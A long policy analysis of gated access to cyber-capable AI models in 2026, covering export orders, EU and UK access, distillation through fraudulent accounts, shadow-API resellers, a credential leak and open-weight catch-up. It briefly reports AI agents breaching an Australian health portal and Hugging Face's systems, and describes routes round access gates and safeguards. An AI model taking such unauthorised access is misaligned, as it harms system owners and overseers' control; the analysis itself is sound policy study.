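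Britain wants these models for its defenders as well as its testers. Narayan said that two government pilots with frontier AI had helped find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities, and that a central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The faster fixes may matter more, because many flaws found under Glasswing still have no patch.

### The EU's three-month wait

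No EU institution had Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks, governments and infrastructure providers use. Their complaint was fair, because a bank in Frankfurt may run the same vulnerable software as a New York bank in the programme.

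OpenAI was quicker to cooperate than Anthropic. It gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, access to a new model while Anthropic was declining a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the invitation to the meeting had come at short notice.

Commission officials then planned a visit to San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for the model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

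ENISA did not begin testing until September. The two sides first had to agree on what Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* calls "secure access" on the European side. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, one open question was how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. Providers normally monitor trusted users who are given a model with fewer safeguards. If the user is a government agency, that monitoring could show a foreign company which public systems are weak and how.

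The US export order also came during the negotiations, and in July Anthropic still needed permission to offer Mythos 5 outside the United States. It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the US government and how much from the security talks.

On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). ENISA had previously received GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). But Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5 nine days earlier, and ENISA did not have the new version (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

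| Model | AISI (Britain) | ENISA (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Published test results the same month | No access at launch |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Before release | From September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Not before release, later access unconfirmed | No access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Before release | By 10 September |

OpenAI's model reached both agencies quickly, so American policy alone doesn't explain the differences. Anthropic's own choices, or the government's closer attention to Anthropic, must also have contributed.

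### Should the Five Eyes go first?

Lori Trahan, the Democratic congresswoman who objected to political appointees choosing customers, wants priority access for the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, she said the administration was wrong to withhold Mythos from these partners, because the United States relies on them. She also wants a "Western stack", a unified set of software tools that allies build on together.

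The June order had cut off Australian security agencies and everyone else abroad. Australia has its own reason to want early information about these models. CNA reported that Australian officials disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in June and gained unauthorised access to files. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, the government said no personal medical records were known to have been accessed.

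David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, welcomed Trahan's idea but said he understood why US companies and officials want to be careful. He suggested that the United States build AI infrastructure in trusted countries such as Australia, where Anthropic is considering a site for training its models. A local data centre would bring jobs and perhaps some influence, but not guaranteed access, because the June order made no exception for allies.

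The Five Eyes are a practical place to start because their agencies already exchange secrets and have procedures for protecting them, so a new arrangement could use existing clearances. But membership is a poor guide to who needs the model. France, Germany and Japan are outside the group, and flaws in their banks can cause problems elsewhere just as easily.

Trahan's proposal would also need to specify whether priority goes only to government agencies or also to companies. The hypothetical Toronto firm would get nothing if companies were excluded. If they were included, its place would depend on which jurisdiction test applied, because the firm is in a Five Eyes country but its majority owner and some of its staff come from outside the group. The Canadian government already has access through Glasswing, so the proposal would make the most difference to governments without such an invitation,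 and to private firms if it included them.

### China checks the service and the speaker

China's main gates are older than the American ones and serve a different purpose. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment if they offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion. These companies must also file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures forbid content that threatens state power and require output to reflect "core socialist values", so a model can violate them even if it is poor at hacking.

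Chinese rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, also require providers to verify users' real identities before letting them publish, for example through a mobile number or identity card number. A phone number is stronger evidence of identity in China than it is for a US provider, because Chinese operators register numbers to identity documents.

Unlike OpenAI's checks on security researchers, the Chinese check applies to ordinary users and gives them access to the standard service. It mainly lets the authorities trace who published something. It could deter criminals who expect the police to use the record to find them, but it doesn't sort users by skill or legitimate need.

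The 2023 measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public there, and they set no limits on foreigners who use Chinese models abroad. The regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

China has other laws that could restrict exports. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation technology and some AI interfaces to its list of restricted technology exports. It could in principle extend these controls to its best hosted models, though not to copies of open-weight models that are already abroad.

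### The EU can restrict a model, but not a class of user

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information from a developer and, if that isn't enough, require access to the model to evaluate it. It can ask the developer to comply with its obligations or reduce a serious risk, and it may first hold a structured dialogue in which the developer offers commitments. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

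This power applies to the model and its developer. If the Commission found an unacceptable risk in Fable 5 and had it withdrawn, an American bank's branch in Dublin and its Irish competitors would all lose access, while the Toronto firm's French tester could still use the model in Canada. The June order, by contrast, restricted the same model according to where people were and whether they were foreign. The EU approach needs no passport checks, but it can't keep a model available to hospitals while denying it to suspicious users, though a developer might offer such tiered access as its own way of reducing the risk.

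Before the Commission's new powers took effect, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once they did, "we will ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos. ENISA got access 39 days after the powers took effect, and the prospect of enforcement may have encouraged Anthropic to settle. However, Anthropic had made its offer in May, and Regnier later attributed the result to constructive collaboration.

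The powers also may not reach the models the Commission would most like to use them on, because they mainly cover models that a developer puts on the EU market. If Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, it can argue that the model isn't on that market, and a threat to have it withdrawn from Europe would have no force. Even a successful demand would let the Commission evaluate the model but would not entitle a bank in Frankfurt to use it.

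### Selling AI while withholding it

The US government also wants foreigners to buy American AI. In July 2025, Executive Order 14320 directed federal agencies to promote its export, and that October the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program. The programme invites groups of companies to offer "full-stack" packages of hardware, software, models and applications, according to Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach To AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* (2025). The wider aims are to build an American-led alliance, counter Chinese influence and coordinate export controls with allies.

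On 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration planned to name more than two dozen companies as AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. The chosen companies could get faster export licences, federal financing and government support for their work abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*.

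Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to announce the plan. He would be helping Anthropic win customers whom he had told it to stop serving five months earlier, when he signed the June order.

The two policies conflict most directly over the packages. A foreign ministry that builds its services on American chips and an American model needs the model to keep working for years. After the sudden loss of Fable 5 in June, a cautious buyer would ask for a fallback, and might consider a Chinese supplier.

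Chips raise a similar problem. In October 2025, the administration announced trade frameworks with Malaysia and Thailand, partly to secure critical minerals. Thirteen months later, the Commerce Department's new chip rule listed both countries as diversion risks. Malaysia and Thailand may find this confusing, though a government can reasonably trade with a country and still worry about smuggling there.

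Officials reconcile the two aims partly through timing. In the AISI case, the White House described the restriction as a period for American review and repairs, after which partners could have the models. Officials also distinguish between products. In July they let Anthropic sell Fable 5, with its safeguards, worldwide, but restricted Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. This compromise can work if the delay is short and foreign customers know roughly how long it will last. AISI's experience suggests that they often won't know, since the British government had to lobby to find out.

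The licensing system helps the government do both, because officials can approve exports quickly for favoured companies and keep the power to refuse. The November chip rule's exemption for American-owned recipients similarly lets an American cloud company expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. That increases American sales and leaves the machines with a company that answers to the US government.

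The arrangement suits the seller better than the buyer, who rents a service that a foreign government can interrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might agree by contract to give notice or provide a substitute model, but they cannot limit the Commerce Department's powers.

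## Does gating keep dangerous capabilities from the people it is meant to stop?

Well-organised outsiders have repeatedly got past the gates on American AI models. In 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of using Claude through tens of thousands of false accounts, a study found academics using American models through unofficial resellers, and a private chat group reportedly reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Even a gate that nobody gets past loses most of its value once an open-weight model can do the same things, and open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to catch up. The best argument for gating is therefore that it delays access to dangerous capabilities, and a lasting gate on dangerous functions can delay access for far longer than a short preview.

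### False accounts

Anthropic's country and ownership rules bar Chinese companies from using Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, still used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and distil the model.

That averages about 670 exchanges per account. The campaigns lasted weeks to months, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. A typical account may therefore have sent no more than a few dozen requests a day, as a keen programmer might. The accounts looked suspicious only as a group, when hundreds of them sent tens of thousands of similar prompts.

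Much of the access came through commercial resellers. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarises a later report, from September, in which Anthropic blamed seven Chinese laboratories. The table compares some of that report's counts with those from February.

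| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count in the summary |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
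| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |

These counts don't give a growth rate, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at spotting campaigns. But Alibaba's count alone is more than nine times the February total. By then, Anthropic had excluded Chinese-owned companies everywhere for most of a year and had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most.

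Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and its February post gives counts and examples but not the underlying records. But OpenAI also told a House committee in February that it had seen signs of DeepSeek trying to distil its models, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same actors on their own platforms.

Even if the counts are accurate, they don't measure how much the laboratories gained from what they took. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "substantial", but the company cannot say precisely how large they were. The February campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and tool use in Claude's ordinary models, not the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. The campaigns are strong evidence that laboratories can evade location and ownership rules, but weaker evidence about the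 stricter checks on a model like Mythos.

### Washington's response to distillation

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. His memo set out plans to share information with US companies, develop good practice for detecting the campaigns and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). The Next Web noted that the memo was non-binding and carried no sanctions. On 22 April a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

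On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six firms in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these firms distilled American models "likely with Chinese government awareness" and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound".

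The agencies allege that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The public had access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in mid-July, so the data could probably have shaped only the last stages of training. If the agencies are right, in that time Moonshot got past Anthropic's country list, its ownership rule and the classifiers meant to catch distillation.

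But in the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. This is a reason for caution about the claims that link particular models, though it doesn't refute the general accusation, which the companies' own reports support.

The agencies want AI companies to watch for unusual patterns of use, share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also recommend stronger identity checks and suggest that providers can switch suspects to a less capable model without telling them. Secretly giving suspects worse answers makes copying less worthwhile without prompting them to try another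 route. However, distillers are presumably a small minority of customers, so unless detection is very accurate, many of the suspects will be honest customers who pay for worse answers without being told.

The other option is to penalise whole companies. Fortune (2026) noted in June that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, in cases that amount to intellectual property theft, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Penalising a company makes more sense than closing its accounts one by one, because it can replace accounts more easily than it can replace foreign suppliers and investors.

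### Resellers

Many people who buy from resellers have no plans to train a rival model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to commercial models, including in countries where the developers don't offer them. The study started with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences in 2024. It identified 92 projects that used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. A search of public code for the same services eventually found 17 of them in 187 papers.

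Most of the papers' authors worked at institutions in regions such as China, where some American models aren't available. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers. The restrictions did not stop these users, who are mostly academics and hardly the people that security restrictions are meant to stop.

Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models at each of three popular services. They compared patterns in the answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the service appeared to supply a different model from the one it advertised, and in three more the answers differed substantially from the official version's. The method was right 96% of the time on models the researchers had set up themselves.

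Buyers can't rely on getting what they paid for. Two of the services offered a "GPT-5" whose answers resembled those of a small Chinese open-weight model. All three supplied a Gemini 2.5 Flash with the right fingerprint, but it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google. The researchers couldn't establish the cause.

How often the services supplied a restricted American model matters more for judging the gates. Of the 24 combinations, six advertised DeepSeek models and 18 advertised models from OpenAI or Google. In 15 of those 18, the fingerprint matched a model from the advertised company, though not always the advertised model. If the fingerprints are correct, the regional restrictions failed in most of these cases.

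The sample is small, and the researchers chose the three services partly for their popularity, so the other 14 may differ. They also tested ordinary models that were current in 2025, not versions with relaxed cyber safeguards. The resellers did not consistently make misuse easier. On several jailbreak tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers through the resellers than through Google. A criminal who bought access this way would have avoided the location check but would probably still have faced many of the model's ordinary safeguards.

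Resale weakens identity checks more, because the provider knows at most who opened the reseller's account, not who sends the requests. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services have since closed. An investigator who traced an attack to one of these services might find only an anonymous seller who has since shut down.

### A leak inside the vetted group

A developer can avoid resellers by admitting only organisations it has vetted, but then it depends on all of them, and on its own contractors, to keep the model secure. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online forum reportedly got access to it. According to The Next Web, the forum exists to gather information about unreleased AI models.

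Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group had used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group supported its claim with screenshots and a live demonstration. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that the group had been using the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

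No harm is known to have followed. But the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, according to Fortune (2026). If so, Anthropic's controls failed for two weeks to keep unauthorised users out of the model the company considered too dangerous to release. A foreign intelligence service would have had stronger reasons to get in, and it would not have shown its access to a journalist, as this group did.

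One case can't show how common such leaks are, especially as the most serious ones might stay secret. But the risk grows with the number of organisations. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of leaking access during a preview (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among 50 organisations would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Glasswing had about that many at first. With 200, roughly its size after the June expansion, the chance would be about 87%.

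A larger preview also helps more defenders, so the smallest preview isn't necessarily the best. But a developer that admits hundreds of organisations should expect a leak and limit how long it lasts. Anthropic's later rule that Defense Access customers must replace their API keys every week is one way to do this.

### Open-weight substitutes

An attacker who can download a comparable model doesn't need to get past a gate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer simulated networks to test on.

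The US Commerce Department's testing centre, publishing under its earlier name, CAISI, reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's cyber abilities with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2. Officials had reportedly ordered a pause on public reports in June, but the assessment dates from July, so the pause was not complete.

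More recently, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber abilities as of 16 October. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, in another recent estimate, put the lag at 5.7 months based on a study of 291 tasks.

| Source | Date | Gap on cyber abilities | Gap on overall abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | |
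| Epoch AI | October 2025 | | 3 months |
| The Decoder, citing Lyptus | 2026 | 5.7 months | |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | |
| CAISI | July 2026 | About 4 months | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | |

AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch's October figure is towards the long end of the range. Because the groups use different tests, the table doesn't show a clear trend. Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the gap in cyber abilities for the models tested in 2026.

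That estimate may be too short for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI considers the model a major advance in writing exploits, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps. In CAISI's ExploitBench tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. A lag of four to seven months would have produced an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. Epoch's October estimate doesn't clearly show that GLM-5.3 reached that level. Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, and counting back from GLM-5.3's release would give an earlier date.

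Open models can still do a lot of damage without matching Mythos, so attackers don't always need a gated one. On 29 October, Epoch reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Safeguards offer little protection once people can download a model, because users can remove them. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

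Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Gating may also speed up the spread of open models. Gordon (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the June ban on foreign users could give a big boost to models from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

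### How much time does a gate buy?

Gating delays attackers only until the developer makes the capability available to everyone, attackers get around the restrictions, or they can get an equally capable model elsewhere, whichever comes first.

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 with roughly 20 approved customers for 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July. If the preview had been the only gate, attackers would have had the same abilities as those customers after it ended. But OpenAI still reserved the dangerous functions for approved Daybreak users after the public release, and such a gate can remain useful until an open model has similar capabilities.

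| Gate on GPT-5.6 | What ends it | Time bought | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview of the whole model | Public release | 13 days | 9 July 2026 |
| Gate on dangerous functions, short estimate | An open model catches up after 4 months | About 122 days | Late October 2026 |
| Gate on dangerous functions, long estimate | An open model catches up after 7 months | About 214 days | Late January 2027 |

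The gate on dangerous functions could therefore provide roughly 9 to 16 times as much delay as the preview. This calculation counts from 26 June and assumes that the gap measured for earlier models also applies to GPT-5.6 and to the skills an attacker wants. It also assumes that no rival offers the same abilities with weaker safeguards, and that attackers can't jailbreak the ordinary model or get an approved account.

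The assumptions about rivals and attackers are the most doubtful. Some people thought GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks, and the jailbreak claim that led to the June export order was about this kind of safeguard. A safeguard can also fail against some attackers and hold against others, so a gate rarely stops working as abruptly as the table suggests.

But even a fairly unreliable gate can outlast a short preview. Suppose a gate on dangerous functions would last five months if nothing went wrong, but has a 10% chance of failing in any given month. It would hold for about 3.7 full months on average. With a 30% monthly chance of failure, it would still hold for an average of almost two months, more than four times as long as the GPT-5.6 preview.

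The extra months matter because repairs take time. Anthropic's average of two weeks to fix a serious bug is longer than a 13-day preview. Four months covers the usual 90-day disclosure period and leaves about a month for users to install the fix. But four months is still too short for much volunteer-run software because of its backlog of unpatched flaws.

A short preview can also make the gate on dangerous functions last longer, because that gate relies on the model's safeguards after release. Spending 13 days testing those safeguards well could keep the gate effective for months longer.

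### Higher costs, casual misuse and a trail

Supporters of gating can accept all of this and still argue that an imperfect gate makes misuse more expensive, deters people who won't make much effort, and leaves records for investigators.

The best evidence that controls increase the effort needed to get around them concerns distillation. In October Anthropic said that, according to early results, its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to harvest, EconoTimes reports. If that is accurate, a laboratory would need 10 to 100 times as many exchanges to collect the same amount. The percentages are the company's own, and they describe how much distillers can extract once they have access, not how many fail an identity check. Resellers' customers may not pay more. Zhang and colleagues describe shadow APIs as cheaper than the official services, so the buyer's main disadvantage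 is not knowing which model they are getting.

Gates plausibly deter casual misusers, since many people give up when a website asks for a passport. But the evidence is thin, because the records look the same whether someone gave up at the check or lost interest. The forum members who reached Mythos Preview seem to have been curious rather than malicious, and the gate didn't stop them, though an insider helped them.

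There is better evidence that gating lets a developer see who is using its model and how, which it could not see if users were running an open-weight model themselves. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during the campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

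However, Anthropic identified the laboratories from network addresses, request data, shared payment methods and the timing of requests, all of which it could collect without checking identity documents. The case therefore supports keeping dangerous models hosted and monitoring their use more than it supports identity checks.

A trail of records is also useful only if somebody can act on it. Anthropic banned accounts, but the resellers replaced them. The people it traced work for companies in China, largely beyond the reach of American courts. The same records would be much more useful against an employee of a vetted bank, which has signed a contract and can dismiss them, or against a hacker in a country that cooperates with US police.

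No published study appears to have measured how many attacks a gate has prevented. It is also unclear what share of rejected applicants were malicious, or how often approved users misuse their access. Providers could answer some of these questions by hiring testers to apply under false identities and publishing how many get through, or by checking whether people they rejected later turn up in police investigations. Anthropic's published counts of fraudulent accounts are less informative, because they can rise when abuse increases or when detection improves, and they leave out the accounts it missed.

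## Who bears the cost of gated access?

Gating mostly burdens honest users, who may lose a model overnight, hand over identity documents or wait while larger companies get access first. When the June 2026 export order shut down Claude Fable 5 for 18 days, standard contracts left nearly all the financial loss with customers. Executives and lawyers have described the disruption at length, but nobody appears to have published a measured figure for the loss. There is also no good evidence yet that gating has pushed customers towards Chinese models.

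### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, said that teams "lost access overnight, with no warning and no recourse", according to Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*. In NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, Chandrakant Agrawal of the software company AppSquadz said that a business that has redesigned a process around the model loses more than a feature. Indian IT companies are particularly exposed because they build AI systems, often on American models, for clients abroad who expect those systems to keep working. Neither executive named a stalled project or gave a figure for any financial loss.

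Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) pointed out that Fable 5 had been live for only three days, which limited the immediate impact. This seems right for most businesses, since few could have rebuilt an important system around it in three days and Claude Opus 4.8 was still available. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* describes Asian and European businesses as locked out of their "AI infrastructure", which is too strong for the same reasons. Willing's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (2026) quotes a post by Alistair Carns, a British MP, who wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model but didn't name any.

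The clearest losses were small and fell on subscribers who had paid to try Fable 5. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds, but only for plans bought or upgraded between 9 and 14 June. Some American users said they had received nothing. Europeans did better because EU law gives consumers 14 days to cancel a digital service without giving a reason. The article relies heavily on forum posts, so it doesn't show how many people got their money back.

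Anthropic had also promised subscribers two weeks of Fable 5 within their plans. They got three days before the order and about seven after the model returned, when they could spend only half their weekly allowance on it, according to Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026). After 7 July they had to pay $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8.

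A similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would do far more damage. Gartner advises companies to work out in advance which tasks can move to another model and which would have to go back to people. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports that 71% of the 1,000 executives surveyed by IBM and Oxford Economics said it would be difficult to switch their main AI supplier. The survey ended in April, so the June shutdown didn't influence the answers, but IBM has a commercial interest in selling companies ways to make switching easier.

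The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh concedes that keeping several models ready may be costly and inefficient (Hengesbaugh, in *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*). Small firms may decide against it, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a large company loses $5,000 for each day without its main model and can keep a tested backup for $30,000 a year. An 18-day shutdown would cost it $90,000, so the backup is worth buying if the yearly chance of such a shutdown is above one in three. A small firm might lose $500 a day and pay $10,000 a year for its backup. The same shutdown would cost it $9,000, so the backup wouldn't pay for itself even if a shutdown happened every year. It would be sensible for the small firm to go without a backup and bear the whole loss from any shutdown.

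### What contracts say about sudden withdrawal

Anthropic's standard commercial terms, as of November 2026, let the company suspend any part of its service that it reasonably believes the law prohibits. The company promises only "reasonable efforts" to give notice and to restore access once the cause is gone. It accepts no liability for losses from a suspension, including lost data and profits. A separate clause excludes lost business and the cost of a substitute from any claim, and caps other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

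If the hypothetical Toronto security firm missed a $200,000 contract because Fable 5 became unavailable, it could not recover the money from Anthropic under these terms. It would also struggle to get a quick hearing, because customers must try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before going to arbitration, which takes place in San Francisco for a Canadian firm. The June shutdown lasted less than half of those 45 days. The terms let customers ask a court for urgent non-monetary relief, but a court could not have ordered Anthropic to restore access illegally.

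Anthropic does not seem to have revised these terms after the shutdown. According to ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right*, the version online in October 2026 was still dated 17 June 2025.

Other suppliers protect themselves in much the same way. They often treat a government order as force majeure, an event outside their control that excuses them from providing the service, while the customer usually still has to pay. The law firm Bristows reports this in *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), drawing on a survey of 20 standard AI contracts in *Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026).

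The 18-day June shutdown was also awkward for customers who had negotiated better terms. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that it was longer than the brief outages that service credits usually cover, but may have been too short to justify ending a contract. The law firm suggests remedies that grow with the length of a shutdown, starting with notice and lower fees, then help moving to another model, and finally a right to end the contract. It also suggests requiring suppliers to tell customers about any threatened export order. Bristows proposes a discount when a supplier substitutes a weaker model.

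These clauses are reasonable, but Bristows says suppliers negotiate only when a deal is large or strategic enough. The Toronto firm would have to accept the standard terms. The risk also remains, because in his 30 June letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

Anthropic blamed the government for the shutdown. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, argued that Anthropic had to fix any vulnerability in its own product, "big or small". Both arguments have some merit, but neither side offered to pay businesses for what they lost.

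### Colleagues on opposite sides of a rule

Nationality rules can also give some members of a team access while denying it to their colleagues. The table applies the wording of Lutnick's first letter to a hypothetical team at a San Francisco AI laboratory and compares the result with that of a simpler rule that admits only US citizens.

| Team member | June order | Citizens only |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in San Francisco | Allowed | Allowed |
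| French citizen with a US green card | Allowed | Refused |
| Iranian citizen with asylum in the US | Probably allowed | Refused |
| Indian citizen on a temporary work visa | Needs a licence | Refused |
| US citizen working from Toronto | Needs a licence | Allowed |

The Indian engineer might have helped build the model and still need the government's permission to work on it. This was unfair, and it was also a practical problem for Anthropic, which had to repair Fable 5's safeguards while its foreign staff could not legally use the model without a licence. Anthropic hasn't said how many employees this affected or whether it slowed the repair.

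If a supplier could check nationality and cut off only the people barred by the rule, its customers would face the same division among their staff. Hengesbaugh advises American companies to find out which members of their US teams could keep using the model under such a rule. Personnel files may not include this information, and employers that ask for it must avoid breaking US laws against discrimination by citizenship or national origin.

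Closing foreign employees' accounts isn't enough either. Greenberg Traurig warns that they can still use a restricted model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent that sends requests to it. Suppose a company's program sends every engineer's code to Fable 5 for review. When the Indian engineer submits code, the program uses the model for her, though she has never logged in to it. The company could identify the person behind each request, which takes work. It could send her code to a weaker model, which would give her slower or worse reviews than her colleagues get. Or it could switch the program off for the whole team, which would repeat Anthropic's solution on a smaller scale.

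The order may also affect where people choose to work in the longer term. Pratyush Kumar, who runs the Indian AI company Sarvam, told Business Standard that AI professionals may increasingly seem aligned with national interests more than with their companies'. That is plausible, but Sarvam competes for the same engineers, and nobody appears to have measured whether the order led any of them to leave the United States or turn down a job there.

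### Identity documents, and people who have none

An identity check leaves somebody with a copy of the user's passport and often a picture of their face. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had compromised a customer service contractor and might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages.

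The images that Persona stores for Anthropic also remain available for appeals, though Persona was not involved in the breach. Each person or company that can open these images gives thieves another way to get them, and a user whose images are stolen can cancel the passport but not replace their face.

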